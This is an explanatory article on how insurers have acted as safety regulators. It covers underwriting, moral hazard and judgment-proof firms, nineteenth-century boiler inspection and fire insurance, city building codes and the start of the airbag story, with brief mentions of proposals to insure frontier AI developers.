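# Insurers as a force for safety before regulation: boilers, fire, airbags and frontier AI

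## How can an insurer end up acting like a regulator?

Regulation by insurance is the idea that insurers can make risky activities safer by trying to reduce their own losses. An insurer pays when its customers' buildings burn or when its customers injure somebody, so it benefits financially from fewer fires and injuries. Since the nineteenth century, some insurers have therefore inspected machinery, written safety codes, tested cars and lobbied legislatures, and in several industries they acted before governments did. Lawyers and economists have long debated how often this happens and how much good it does, and have recently extended the debate to companies that build advanced AI systems.

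### Pooling, premiums and the worry about carelessness

Insurance works by pooling risk. Suppose a thousand homeowners each face a 1% chance per year of a fire that would cost $100,000. Nobody can tell which houses will burn, but about ten will, at a total cost of about $1 million. If every owner pays $1,000 into a common fund, plus something for the insurer's expenses and profit, the fund covers the fires and no owner faces ruin. This payment is the premium, the price a policyholder pays for cover.

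Before selling a policy, an insurer has to assess the risk, decide whether to take it on, and set the price and conditions. This work is called underwriting. An insurer that skimps on it and charges everyone the same price will lose its safest customers to cheaper competitors. *Encouraging Insurers to Regulate* (Logue, 2015) explains that their departure raises the average cost of covering everyone who stays. So even an insurer with no interest in safety as such gathers detailed information about who is dangerous and why, which is much the same information a government safety agency would want.

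Fire insurance pays for the policyholder's own losses, while liability insurance pays for harm the policyholder causes to others, for instance when a court orders a haulage firm to compensate a pedestrian. According to *Liability Insurance and Accident Prevention* (Abraham, 2005), insurers brought liability insurance from Britain to the United States in the 1880s and sold it to employers whose workers might sue them. For much of the century before that, judges and legal writers had distrusted anything that resembled it. In 1873, when the US Supreme Court considered whether a railway could contract out of liability for its own carelessness, it quoted a New York judge who blamed such contracts for a rise in accidents.

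Resistance to liability insurance lasted longer in some places than others. The Soviet Union banned such cover altogether, as the economist Steven Shavell recounts in *On the Social Function and the Regulation of Liability Insurance* (2000). In the United States, liability insurance became nearly universal. Shavell cites figures showing that insurers paid about $61 billion of the $65 billion in liability payments made in 1990.

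The judges feared what is now called moral hazard, the weakening of a policyholder's reason to take care once someone else pays for the loss. A driver whose insurer pays for every dent, for example, has less reason to park carefully. Liability insurance can likewise weaken the threat of a lawsuit, which is supposed to make people careful by making them pay for the harm they do. *What is Insurance for Tort Law?* (2026), an article in the *Virginia Law Review*, concludes that liability insurance has both strengthened and weakened that deterrent since the insurance was invented.

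The deterrent has another weakness, even where nobody has insurance. A person or firm is judgment-proof when it cannot pay for the harm it could cause. A company with $10 million in assets loses the same $10 million whether it causes $10 million of damage or $10 billion, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it no extra reason to guard against the larger disaster. Big companies are judgment-proof too if the possible catastrophe is big enough. Liability insurance helps victims because they can draw on the insurer's money as well as the firm's. But nearly every policy caps what the insurer will pay, and Logue (1994) points out in *Solving the Judgment-Proof Problem* that some insured parties therefore remain judgment-proof above the cap.

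### Tools that work on the policyholder

The law professors Ben-Shahar and Logue made the best-known case for insurers as regulators in *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012). They argued that insurers often know more about a risk than a public agency does and, unlike an agency, lose money when they misjudge it. They also gave two reasons why an insurer would want its customers to be careful. An insurer that finds a cheap way to prevent losses can offer a lower premium than its rivals, and once a customer has paid for the year, the insurer keeps more of that premium if there are fewer losses. They repeated these two reasons in a shorter version for the Cato Institute.

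Most of the techniques they list influence the insurer's own policyholders through the insurance contract. An insurer cannot raise the premium of a company it does not insure, but it can use safety research and lobbying to influence parties it has no contract with, such as a carmaker or a legislature.

An insurer's most basic tool is price. Insurers charge less to customers who can show that they take precautions, and many raise the premium after a claim. Ben-Shahar and Logue cite LoJack, a transmitter that helps police recover stolen cars, for which American car insurers often took 20% off the premium. Insurers of pollution risks have offered up to 30% off to firms that join private environmental programmes with stricter codes than the law requires. A discount leaves the choice with the customer. A factory that can make the change cheaply will do so, and one that would find it very expensive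 can pay the higher premium instead. Economists compare this to a Pigouvian tax, a charge set equal to the harm an activity does to others. Many insurers fall short of this, though. Logue concedes that some adjust their prices barely or not at all, because finding out what each customer is doing costs too much.

A deductible is the part of each loss that the policyholder must pay before the insurer pays anything. It encourages care even when the insurer cannot watch the customer. Shavell illustrates the principle with a policy that covers only part of the loss. Somebody faces a 10% chance of owing $100,000, and a $1,000 precaution would cut the chance to 7%. If he has full cover and the insurer cannot see whether he takes the precaution, he has no reason to take it, and the fair premium is $10,000. If he buys only $60,000 of cover, he still has $40,000 of his own at stake. The precaution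 is then worth 3% of $40,000 to him, or $1,200, so he takes it. The insurer can predict this and charges 7% of $60,000, or $4,200. He bears more risk than under full cover, but he may well prefer the cheaper policy.

Insurers also write conditions and exclusions into the contract. Property insurers sometimes insist on stricter building standards than the local code. Exclusions remove certain kinds of loss from cover, and insurers tend to aim them at losses the policyholder could have avoided. Most liability policies exclude harm that the policyholder intended, and environmental policies generally exclude gradual pollution, which a site's owner is likely to know about. Insurers often enforce their requirements after an accident. They largely trust the answers on application forms, then closely check the forms of the few customers who make a claim, and can cancel a policy if they find an important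 falsehood. Ben-Shahar and Logue defend this as a cheap way to keep applicants honest. In liability insurance, however, cancelling a policy may leave an injured third party with nobody who can pay.

Insurers also inspect their customers and advise them on safety. Pollution insurers send engineers to see how a landfill is built, and insurers of manufacturers review product designs and warning labels. Baker and Swedloff (2013), in *Regulation by Liability Insurance*, explain why a customer might take such advice seriously. A client who gets bad safety advice from a consultant has to prove negligence to recover anything, but an insurer pays for a covered loss whether its advice was good or bad, so it has a financial stake in the advice.

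Logue is surprised that insurers do so little of this, given how well placed they are to do it. One possible reason is that courts in most American states can hold an insurer liable to third parties for a careless inspection. Officials at several large insurers told him that this liability made them reluctant to get involved in customers' safety decisions. He could not check the claim, because only the insurers have the data.

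Finally, an insurer can refuse to sell a policy. A refusal comes close to a ban where people cannot do without insurance. Most people need a mortgage to buy a house and need insurance to get the mortgage, most American states forbid driving without liability cover, and a doctor without malpractice insurance will struggle to practise. Elsewhere a refusal has much less effect, because an insurer has no power to shut a firm down. A firm that can legally operate without cover may carry on without having to meet the insurer's conditions.

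### Tools that reach other people and the law

A car insurer has a contract with the driver but not with the company that designed the car, even though the design may matter more than anything the driver does. Insurers can respond by paying for research and publishing the results. American car insurers fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which crash-tests new models and rates them. A manufacturer with a poor rating risks losing buyers. Property insurers fund a laboratory that simulates hurricanes and other hazards to see which construction methods survive.

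Insurers can also put pressure on governments. The American insurance industry grades local building codes and how well officials enforce them, and individual insurers may use the grades when they set premiums. Homeowners in a town with lax rules can then pay more, which gives local politicians a reason to tighten the rules. Ben-Shahar and Logue observe that without the grades there is little political pressure to improve a building code, except perhaps after a disaster. Insurers have also lobbied directly for stricter laws, most famously over airbags.

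It is less obvious why any single insurer should pay to support better research and stricter laws, since these reduce claims for the whole industry, including competitors who contributed nothing. That helps explain why so much of the work goes through jointly funded bodies. Baker and Swedloff can only suggest that an insurer may hope to make its brand better known or to get kinder treatment from its own regulators. They add that the government may take over enforcement once there is a new law.

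*The Dark Side of Insurance* raises the possibility that insurers will use their political influence against safer technology, since people would buy less insurance if there were fewer accidents. Ben-Shahar and Logue think insurers have the opposite incentive, because fewer losses lead to lower premiums, which attract more customers. Both effects are plausible, and which is larger probably depends on the market. Insurers have a much clearer incentive to prevent losses under policies they have already sold than to reduce the risk permanently.

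### A worked example

Suppose a firm has $10 million in assets and a 1% chance each year of causing a $100 million accident. A precaution that costs $0.3 million a year would halve that chance. This would cut the expected damage from $1 million a year to $0.5 million, which saves society more than the precaution costs. Whether the firm buys it depends on who would pay for the accident and how much the payer can see of what the firm does. The table assumes that the insurer charges exactly the expected loss, with nothing added for expenses.

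| Situation | Firm's expected yearly cost without the precaution | With the precaution, before paying for it | Saving | Does the firm spend $0.3 million? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No insurance | $0.10 million | $0.05 million | $0.05 million | No |
| Full cover, insurer sees the precaution and prices it | $1.00 million | $0.50 million | $0.50 million | Yes |
| Full cover, insurer cannot see the precaution | $1.00 million | $1.00 million | None | No |

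The uninsured firm can lose at most its $10 million, so it weighs the precaution against a tenth of the real damage and skips it. If it buys full cover at a price that follows the risk, its premium reflects the whole $100 million, and being careful saves it $0.2 million a year overall. But if the insurer cannot tell a careful firm from a careless one, it must charge both the same, and the firm gains nothing by being careful.

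A deductible would not solve the problem in that last case, though it did in Shavell's example. Halving a 1% chance is worth $0.3 million only to someone with at least $60 million at stake, and this firm has $10 million. Threatening to refuse the claim if an investigation later shows that the firm skipped the precaution does not work either. The most the firm can lose that way is its $10 million, and a 1% chance of that is an expected loss of $0.1 million a year. Tools that rely on the policyholder's own money are ineffective when the policyholder has too little of it, so the insurer has to find out about the precaution before the accident.

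The firm also would not choose to buy this insurance. Cover and the precaution together would cost it $0.8 million a year, while its expected loss without either is $0.1 million. Nine-tenths of the premium would pay for damage that the firm could never have paid for itself, which its owners would see as wasted money. An unusually cautious firm might buy some cover anyway, but Shavell shows that judgment-proof parties tend to buy too little or none. This is the standard argument for making liability insurance compulsory.

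However, compulsory insurance can backfire. Suppose a cheaper precaution costs $0.03 million a year and also halves the risk. An uninsured firm would buy it, because it saves $0.05 million. If the law forces the firm to hold full cover from an insurer that cannot see what it does, the firm no longer gets that saving, so it doesn't buy the precaution. Shavell concludes that where insurers cannot observe care, compulsory full cover makes carelessness worse, and a ban on liability insurance might be better. The one advantage he sees in compulsory cover in that case is that insurers can usually measure how much of an activity a customer does, such as miles driven or oil shipped, and a premium that rises with each mile or gallon discourages doing too much of it.

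Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, says insurance has a net regulatory effect when the insurer's efforts to prevent losses outweigh the moral hazard that the cover creates, so that people suffer less harm than if the same policyholder were uninsured. In the example, the insurer that can see the $0.3 million precaution and reflects it in the premium achieves this effect. When the insurer cannot see the $0.03 million precaution, its customer is less safe than it would be uninsured.

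Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has a commercial interest in the subject. He developed the definition to apply it to the companies that build the most capable AI models, but his reasoning applies more widely. An insurer can improve a policyholder's conduct only if that conduct was already flawed, whether because the firm is judgment-proof, expects a government bailout, is racing its competitors or has overconfident managers. A firm with none of these problems already takes the precautions worth taking, even without insurance.

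Scholars agree that insurers sometimes have a net regulatory effect, but disagree about how often. Ben-Shahar and Logue find examples in many industries, while the law professors Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz argue that insurers mostly just limit the carelessness that insurance itself creates.

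## What did insurers do about exploding boilers and burning buildings before the law acted?

Steam boiler explosions and building fires are two of the oldest examples of insurers trying to prevent the losses they paid for. In both cases, insurers inspected factories and wrote technical rules well before most governments did. Some insurers also successfully opposed public inspection or agreed on prices with their competitors, and much of the evidence that insurers prevented losses comes from their own reports.

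### Boiler inspection with a guarantee attached

A steam boiler is a closed metal vessel in which a fire turns water into steam. If the pressure rises too far, or corrosion thins the plates, it can burst with enough force to throw it half a mile. Eighteenth-century boilers rarely worked above 10 pounds per square inch and seldom exploded. In the early nineteenth century engineers began to use pressures above 30 pounds, and many of the people who ran the new boilers did not understand them. Bartrip's *The State and the Steam-Boiler in Nineteenth-Century Britain* describes men who put bricks on safety valves to raise the pressure, and a twelve-year-old boy in sole charge of boilers with four storeys of workers above him.

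The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, now called HSB, estimates that American boilers exploded almost once every four days during the 1850s. In April 1865, three of the four boilers on the steamboat *Sultana* burst on the Mississippi near Memphis. HSB puts the death toll at over 1,800, while *The True Harnessing of Steam*, from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), puts it at more than 1,500.

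Some young businessmen in Hartford, Connecticut, began discussing boiler explosions in 1857 in a society they called the Polytechnic Club. They proposed to sell inspection and insurance as a single product. Inspections would make boilers safer, and insurance would give owners a reason to let inspectors in. The insurer would also have a reason to inspect carefully, since it would have to pay if an inspector missed something. Members of the club helped found Hartford Steam Boiler on this plan in June 1866.

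Both boiler insurance with inspection and some safety laws existed before the company was founded. A Manchester firm had sold such insurance since 1859. Congress had passed steamboat safety acts in 1838 and 1852, according to a discussion of the *Steamboat Act of 1838 and 1852*. *Fales & Gray Explosion Underscores Need for a Hartford Hospital* reports that Connecticut itself enacted a boiler inspection law about ten years after an 1854 explosion at a Hartford factory, so that law was passed shortly before the company was founded.

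Hartford inspected boilers more thoroughly than the law required, as its president explained in a monthly report published in 1869 in Scientific American's *Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance*. State and city laws called only for a hydraulic test, in which the inspector fills the boiler with water under pressure to see whether it holds. That test does not reveal scale or internal corrosion. Hartford's inspectors also climbed inside where they could, and one of them knocked a hole through a plate by tapping it with his hammer. That month they examined 332 boilers and found 226 defects, 26 of which they judged dangerous. Twenty-two safety valves carried too much weight. Four boilers were beyond repair, and their owners were replacing them. The company insured a boiler only after the owner had put it in good order.

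Fitch's *Some Distinctive Features of Steam Boiler Underwriting*, a paper for the fiftieth anniversary of American boiler insurance, describes how premiums funded inspections. In the early years, a plant with two boilers and $4,000 of cover paid $40 a year if it ran at 80 pounds of pressure, and up to $60 if it ran higher. By Fitch's time, about half of all premiums went to inspection, so customers were buying an engineer's visits as much as financial cover. Fitch warned that insurers who cut inspection spending heavily risked a proportionally larger rise in claims.

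Hartford's early policies insured the boiler, the machinery and the buildings for stated sums. Cover for deaths and injuries came later. For some years, then, Hartford had a direct financial stake in the owner's property but not in his workers' lives, although a sound boiler protected both.

Between 1906 and 1915 inspectors recorded almost 1.7 million boiler defects, a little over 10% of them dangerous. These figures show that the inspectors were busy and that boilers were often in poor condition, but not how many of those boilers would have exploded or how many of the faults a careful owner would have found anyway.

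### Britain's private inspectors and the 1882 Act

Britain kept better records of explosions, and its boiler insurers had more influence on the law. Recorded explosions rose from 104 in the 1840s to 248 in the 1850s and 483 in the 1860s. Those in the 1860s killed 710 people. Better recording and wider use of steam explain some of the rise, but Bartrip finds that deaths grew faster than the horsepower of stationary engines.

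In 1855 the engineer William Fairbairn and 271 Manchester steam users set up an association that employed trained inspectors to examine its members' boilers. Members paid £2 to join and thirty shillings a year for each boiler. Fairbairn wanted to prevent explosions and to remove "any pretence for Government inspection". His inspectors could only advise, and the association lost nothing if a boiler they had passed blew up. Customers disliked that, and several companies began to offer inspection with insurance. The association objected that insurance would encourage carelessness, a problem known as moral hazard. But it was losing business, and in 1864 it agreed to pay when a boiler it had inspected exploded.

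The British experience shows a weakness in the Polytechnic Club's idea. An insurer's guarantee gives it an incentive to prevent accidents only in proportion to the sum it stands to lose. Many owners bought a token policy, perhaps for £100 of cover, because it was a cheap way to get an inspection. With so little at risk, the insurer sometimes did not bother to inspect.

Insurers also had trouble making owners comply. Many owners would not stop production to let an inspector inside the boiler, so the insurer either dropped the policy or inspected only the outside. Charles Thompson, chairman of the National Boiler Insurance Company, told a parliamentary committee in 1870 that his firm had no power to condemn a boiler and could only refuse to renew the policy. He knew of rejected boilers that had stayed in use and later exploded.

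Bartrip accepts that inspected boilers had good safety records. But a witness before the same committee suggested that the firms paying for inspection had careful managers who would have looked after their boilers anyway. An insurer can also improve its record by dropping a bad boiler, which makes no one safer if the owner keeps running it. Independent inspection also covered only a minority of boilers, fewer than 20,000 out of at least 100,000 in the country in 1870, by one insurance manager's estimate.

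The private inspectors nonetheless fought hard against a public service that would have covered the boilers they did not inspect. In 1869 three members of Parliament proposed that the Board of Trade, a government department, should register and inspect every boiler. Directors of one boiler insurer travelled to London to lobby against the bill, and its sponsors withdrew it in August. Bartrip thinks such pressure was probably the reason. A committee whose chairman sat on the Manchester association's governing body then studied the question. It decided against compulsory inspection, partly because its members feared that owners would feel less responsible for safety once somebody else had checked the boiler. They preferred to make owners prove that an explosion was not their fault.

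Parliament passed the Boiler Explosions Act in 1882, on a bill from the Manchester association's president. The Act required explosions to be reported to the Board of Trade and allowed the Board to investigate them, but it did not require preventive inspections. Trade unions backed further bills in the 1880s for compulsory inspection, trained attendants or compulsory insurance. All of them failed, largely because the private inspection bodies opposed them.

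Bartrip concludes that private inspection almost certainly delayed government action and never brought explosions under control. Deaths did fall, from about 70 a year in the 1860s to about 30 a year between 1883 and 1885, even as the use of steam grew. The fall may owe something to private inspection, but also to stronger steel, better riveting, better medical care and an 1880 law that made employers liable for more injuries to their workers. Bartrip does not try to separate their effects, and the evidence would hardly allow it.

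### From Brockton to the American boiler code

American boilers were still exploding often after Hartford had been in business for two decades. Scientific American's *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere* reprints Hartford's count of 170 explosions and 259 deaths in 1880. ASME gives 159 explosions for the same year, more than 2,000 for the following decade, and about 100,000 boilers in service by 1890. That is at least one explosion a year for every 500 boilers. Britain in the 1860s had about 48 explosions a year among 100,000 to 200,000 boilers, or one for every 2,000 to 4,000. The two countries may not have counted explosions in the same way, but Fitch also believed that Americans did worse and blamed the national habit of hurry. These figures show that voluntary insurance had not solved the problem for the country, though they don't compare insured boilers with uninsured ones.

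In March 1905 a boiler exploded in a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, and the blast and fire killed 58 people. After a public outcry, a five-person Board of Boiler Rules drafted a short set of rules, which the Massachusetts legislature endorsed. The rules limited pressure, for example to 25 pounds per square inch for cast-iron systems, and covered details such as rivets. ASME published a fuller national code in 1914. Some boiler makers objected to the pressure limits, and several railway managers wanted different inspection rules for locomotives. One Philadelphia engineer accused ASME of trying to sabotage his company.

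It is hard to say how much insurers contributed to these rules. HSB claims that its "Hartford Standards" quickly became the specifications for designing, building and maintaining boilers. ASME credits itself with assembling the Massachusetts board and doesn't mention insurers. Both organisations are describing their own achievements. But insurers had spent forty years collecting information about how boilers fail, and the engineers who wrote the code probably used some of it.

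The new laws also gave the insurers' inspectors legal backing that Thompson's inspectors in Britain had lacked. Many states came to accept a certificate from a licensed insurance inspector in place of a visit from a state official, which saved the states the cost of employing many inspectors of their own. An owner who disliked the insurer's demands could still cancel the policy, but he then had to satisfy the state.

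Most locomotive boilers had no insurance, and Fitch describes their accident record as extremely bad. A few years before he wrote, the federal Interstate Commerce Commission had begun requiring its approval for the design, construction and inspection of locomotive boilers. Fitch saw noticeably fewer explosions in the figures for the latest year or two and thought the ruling was probably the reason. That is a short period, but Fitch was writing for insurance men and had no obvious reason to flatter a government agency.

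### Mill owners who insured one another

According to the historian Dalit Baranoff, America's early fire insurance companies grew out of volunteer fire brigades, and nobody expected the companies to make money. A society in Charleston opened in 1735 and collapsed after a large fire in 1741. The Philadelphia Contributionship, founded in 1752 with Benjamin Franklin as its main organiser, lasted longer. It was a mutual insurer, meaning its policyholders owned it.

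The Contributionship has become a favourite example for people who want insurers to manage new dangers. In *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, Trout, Dattani and Kvist credit it with encouraging brick construction, spreading good practice and improving firefighting equipment, and they write that Franklin solved the city's fire crisis with market incentives instead of regulation. All three have ties to a company that hopes to profit from AI insurance. The early mutuals also grew out of fire brigades, so it is hard to separate the effects of the insurance from those of the firefighting.

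*Financial History* (2011) reports that American insurers before the Civil War gave discounts to customers who hired a night watchman or bought the best equipment against fire and theft. *Constructing Modern Fire Brigades* describes how many insurers in Britain supplied fire engines and firemen, and pressed town councils to take over firefighting.

The most thorough programme came from New England's textile mills. Zachariah Allen, a Rhode Island mill owner, altered his mill to make a fire less likely and asked his insurer for a lower premium, but the insurer refused. According to *Our history* by FM, the company that grew out of his venture, Allen then recruited other owners who shared his approach to form a mutual that would insure only well-protected factories. The mutual started in 1835, and others copied it.

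Members paid a deposit at the start of each term and got back whatever remained after losses and expenses. If the deposits ran short, the company could demand more, up to five times the original premium. Each owner's costs therefore depended on how carefully the others ran their mills. Atkinson, president of the Boston Manufacturers Mutual since 1878, gives the best description of this system in *The Prevention of Loss by Fire* (1900). He reports that none of the associated companies had needed to ask members for more money since 1850, even after the great fires in Chicago and Boston.

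When Atkinson took over, a company officer visited each mill about once a year, usually a few weeks before the policy ran out. Atkinson introduced quarterly inspections, with the companies sharing the cost, and cancelled a large amount of insurance on mills that could not meet his standard. He also sorted past losses into ten classes of property. Losses in one class came to more than 60% of the premiums it had paid, compared with only 10% in another. The company then required better protection in the worst classes and charged them higher rates.

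Atkinson also tabulated the causes of past fires and found that a surprising number began with broken lanterns. He could not find a single safe lantern in the mills, so the insurers spent five years working with a manufacturer to develop a cheap one. He also investigated lubricating oil, because a fire in one weaving room had jumped from loom to loom without touching things in between, and he suspected vapour from the oil. In a test, the oil lost 24% of its weight or volume in ten hours at 140 degrees. Atkinson told the makers of such oils that he would warn every member against using their products. They threatened to sue and he invited them to do so, but they changed their methods instead. Several members told him that they saved more on oil over the next two years than they paid for insurance.

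Henry Parmelee, a Connecticut piano maker, developed an automatic sprinkler to lower his insurance premiums. He patented it in August 1874 and got the reduction, according to Today in Connecticut History's *A Piano Maker’s Play to Cut Insurance Rates Nets Him Millions* (2023). This type of sprinkler is a valve in a ceiling pipe that opens when a fire heats it, so it can release water before anyone notices the smoke.

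Atkinson recalls that in 1878 insurers knew about sprinklers but paid them little attention. A handful of mill owners had installed them on their own initiative. Atkinson had decided that the mutual system would break down unless it could deal with larger factories and faster machines, so he told his fellow insurance officers that sprinklers must become a condition of cover, whatever the cost. Some were sceptical and two were firmly opposed. More than half of the mills had sprinklers within ten years, and nearly all within twenty. British manufacturers needed persuading too. Canutesoft's *History of fire sprinkler systems 1881 1888* recounts a demonstration in March 1882, for which Parmelee and a local insurer hired an old cotton mill in Bolton with floors soaked in fifty years of oil.

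The mutuals had low losses, but they also chose their customers. They accepted good factories, dropped poor ones, and judged the managers as carefully as the buildings. Comparing their losses with those of insurers that took ordinary warehouses would therefore exaggerate what the inspections achieved.

Atkinson's experience with paper mills is harder to explain in this way, because the mutuals kept a dangerous class of customer and changed it. Paper mills had suffered far more than the average loss, partly because of the hollow roofs over their machines. Instead of dropping them all, the mutuals raised the mills' rates, helped form a separate mutual in which mill owners would learn fire protection as directors, and persuaded the owners to change how they built. Over the last decade of the century, Atkinson's company had no paper-mill loss above $5,000. Some of the worst mills may have left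 when their rates went up, and the evidence is Atkinson's own account of a scheme he ran.

A more independent source confirms part of his account. In a review of Sara Wermiel's history *The Fireproof Building*, McSwain (2000) notes that the factory mutuals required sprinklers, outside ladders and stairways separated from the work floors. These features belonged to "slow-burning" construction, a fairly cheap way to limit a fire. Buildings of iron, masonry and tile cost much more, and Wermiel argues that government contracts and building regulations gave architects and manufacturers the incentive to develop them.

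Atkinson knew that his system would not work in a crowded city. A mill owner could control nearly everything that might set his mill alight, but a shopkeeper was also at risk from whatever his neighbour stored in the cellar.

### City insurers and their price agreements

Stock companies, which are insurers owned by shareholders, insured most city property, but they were financially fragile. A single fire in 1835 bankrupted 23 of New York City's 26 local fire insurers. Companies responded by selling policies in many cities, and competition then pushed premiums too low to pay for the next disaster. The Chicago fire of 1871 ruined 68 insurers, and policyholders there recovered only about 40% of what they were owed. A fire in Boston a year later ruined another 32 insurers.

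In 1866, 75 companies formed the National Board of Fire Underwriters. Crawford and Goh (2025), in *Insurance for Physical Climate Risk Management*, present it as an effort to set reasonable terms of cover and reduce the risk of fire. Baranoff describes it as an attempt to fix prices, which had failed by 1870 because of competition. A second attempt after the Chicago and Boston fires also failed. In 1877 the members left pricing to local boards of insurance agents, and the National Board turned to fire prevention and statistics. The order of events supports Baranoff's account, since the Board made prevention its main work after it had failed to control prices.

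The local boards controlled prices, which weakened insurers' interest in preventing fires. Suppose an insurer keeps 5% of its premiums as profit. If fires become half as common and premiums fall to match, its profit also falls by half. It gains from prevention only while prices lag behind losses, or if it can win customers from rivals by charging less, which a price agreement prevents. The sociologist Marc Schneiberg says in an interview for *Conflagration in Baltimore* (Rhodes, 2015) that insurers who could keep premiums in the right proportion to losses did not much mind high losses, because they could raise rates.

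Spreading the risk made matters worse, because no single company had much reason to pay for a careful inspection. Twenty or more companies might share the insurance on one large building, each covering $1,000 or $2,000 of it. Wermiel told Rhodes that critics at the time even accused insurers of making cities more dangerous by charging the same rates for safe and unsafe buildings.

The accusation that insurers grew rich on fires is weaker. Crawford and Goh report that the industry's underwriting, which excludes investment earnings, lost nearly $80 million between 1860 and 1907. The San Francisco earthquake and fire of 1906 alone wiped out all the underwriting profit since 1860. The Merritt Committee, a New York legislative inquiry, investigated profiteering in 1910 and found that most companies made only modest profits. The price agreements also benefited customers by letting insurers build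 up reserves. Insurers paid about 90% of claims after the Baltimore fire of 1904 and again after San Francisco. Baranoff concludes in *Shaped by Risk* that the industry turned fire from an unmanageable physical hazard into a financial risk. That was a considerable achievement, but it is different from preventing fires.

### How a missing fire door became a charge

Unlike a lone insurer, the local boards could inspect a building once on behalf of every company and split the cost among them. Some boards used these inspections to introduce schedule rating, which sets the price of cover from a list of the building's features.

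Suppose the base rate for a brick warehouse is $0.80 a year for each $100 of cover. The schedule adds $0.15 for an open lift shaft, which lets fire spread from floor to floor, and $0.10 for an inside doorway with no fire door. The owner then pays $1.05 per $100, or $1,050 a year on $100,000 of cover. A $300 fire door would cut the bill by $100 a year and pay for itself in three years. Under the older system, an agent set the rate from his own knowledge of the neighbourhood, so the owner might never learn how much a fire door would save him.

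Reformers within the industry argued for schedules for years with limited success, until political pressure helped them. Customers resented insurers' price agreements, and by 1906 nineteen states had passed laws against them. Large rate increases after the Baltimore and San Francisco fires angered customers further, while the factory mutuals were taking away industrial business. The Merritt Committee proposed a settlement that let insurers keep setting rates together if they supplied uniform statistics and charged similar buildings the same price, with the state reviewing the result. Edward Beddall, an insurance executive, assured the committee that premiums would fall quickly if fire losses did, which is why owners had a reason to cooperate with schedule rating and why insurers had been in no hurry to prevent fires.

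Insurers also used rates to put pressure on whole cities. They bargained with officials and trade associations, offering lower rates if a city passed a building code or tore down a dangerous row of buildings. In Rochester, New York, property owners faced a temporary increase of 25% or 33% if the fire brigade or the building code failed to satisfy the insurers. Competition would have made such a surcharge difficult to impose, but insurers had agreed on prices. Although these agreements weakened each company's interest in safety, they allowed the industry as a whole to demand it.

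### Insurers' codes become city law

The National Board published a model building law in 1891, and the Baltimore fire of February 1904 brought it to a larger audience. The fire began in the basement of a supposedly fireproof building, burned for more than 30 hours and destroyed over 1,500 buildings. Fire crews came from Washington, but their hoses did not fit Baltimore's hydrants.

In 1905 the Board issued a full model building code and sent it to cities around the country. Many city councils adopted it as an ordinance, either whole or with changes. The rules then bound every builder in the city, including those with no insurance. The insurers had been working on the guidelines for years, but Baranoff told Rhodes that it took the fires in Baltimore and San Francisco to make cities and states more willing to adopt them.

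The Board also sent engineers to inspect crowded city centres. By May 1906 they had examined 55 cities at a cost of $183,635, reporting on each one's defences and recommending the new code. Within eighteen months of the first report, 43 of the cities had spent a total of $5 million on fire protection. St Louis carried out 55% of the recommendations within a year. Some cities would surely have spent money after the Baltimore fire without any report from insurers, but the engineers told them what to buy, and Rhodes finds that many acted partly to lower their insurance rates.

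Electricity raised a different problem because insurers could not tell a safe lamp from a dangerous one by looking. Insurers were so worried about the miles of wiring at the 1893 Chicago World's Fair that they considered refusing to cover it. They hired William Henry Merrill, a young electrical engineer, to inspect the wiring. The next year, two insurance associations paid for him to open a testing laboratory, which became Underwriters Laboratories. In 1895 it carried out 75 tests with a staff of three and a budget of $3,000. By 1916 its budget had grown to $300,000.

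The National Board became the laboratory's main backer, but manufacturers increasingly paid for the testing because shoppers trusted the laboratory's label. The manufacturers' fees meant that the laboratory no longer depended entirely on insurers, who had little reason to pay for research that also helped their competitors. However, the laboratory takes money from the firms whose products it judges, so it has to protect its reputation for being strict.

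The laboratory's tests informed written rules. In 1892 the National Board brought together insurance inspectors of electric lighting to prepare an electrical code. It published one in 1897, and a revised version is still in use. The National Fire Protection Association, which insurance men had founded in 1896 largely to agree on one way of installing sprinklers, later took over the electrical code. Cities and states have copied the association's standards into law ever since.

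American cities stopped burning down in the decades that followed, though insurers were only one cause. Rhodes lists electricity, electrical standards, building codes and better firefighting alongside the improvements owners made to lower their rates. Crawford and Goh go further, crediting the early work of the National Board and Underwriters Laboratories with much of the fall in house fires between 1980 and 2023. But that work was done long before 1980, and much else about houses has changed since.

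The danger also outlasted the 1905 code. In June 1914 a fire destroyed about a third of Salem, Massachusetts, although the historian Peter Hoffer calls Baltimore's the last American fire to grow from a single source into a citywide disaster. The Salem fire also consumed the Naumkeag cotton mills, which led the factory mutuals to send their members a special report, Smith's *Salem Conflagration and Destruction of the Mills of Naumkeag Steam Cotton Co*. Fourteen years earlier Atkinson had written that no fire in the large factory cities had yet spread destructively from one insured mill to another, but the Salem mills burned in a fire that also destroyed the city around them.

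## What did insurers do in the fight over airbags?

American car insurers pushed for airbags through research, advertising, lobbying and eventually lawsuits. A boiler insurer could refuse to cover a factory until the owner repaired his boiler, but car insurers had no such power over car design because they insured drivers, not carmakers. They could not make an airbag a condition of cover when almost no car on sale had one. The fight lasted from 1969, when the federal government first proposed to require automatic protection in crashes, until 1991, when Congress passed a law requiring airbags.

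*Safety Sells* (Albaum 2005) tells most of this history in detail, but Albaum was an officer of a car insurer that supported airbag rules. He also sat for eighteen years on the board of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that car insurers fund, and the institute supported his study. He does not claim to be neutral, though he says the institute never tried to guide his views. For public events he relies on hearings, court opinions and government dockets, which other people can check. His account of decisions inside the insurance companies comes largely from interviews with the insurers' lawyers. He also builds on John Graham's *Auto Safety* (1989) and read Graham's interview notes, so the two books are not fully independent.

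### Regulators moved first

Congress passed the first federal law on car safety in 1966. It led to the agency now called the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets standards for new cars. The law requires the agency to specify performance, such as the maximum forces on a crash dummy, and to let manufacturers choose the technology. The agency's first head, William Haddon, was a public health specialist who favoured measures that protect people without requiring them to act, as pasteurisation does for milk drinkers. Seat belts had to be fastened, and only about a fifth of motorists wore them in the late 1960s.

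When a sensor detects a frontal crash, gas fills the folded airbag within about 40 milliseconds, before the occupant can hit the inside of the car. Regulators called airbags passive restraints because they work without any action by the occupant. The term also covers automatic seat belts, which stretch across the occupant when the door closes.

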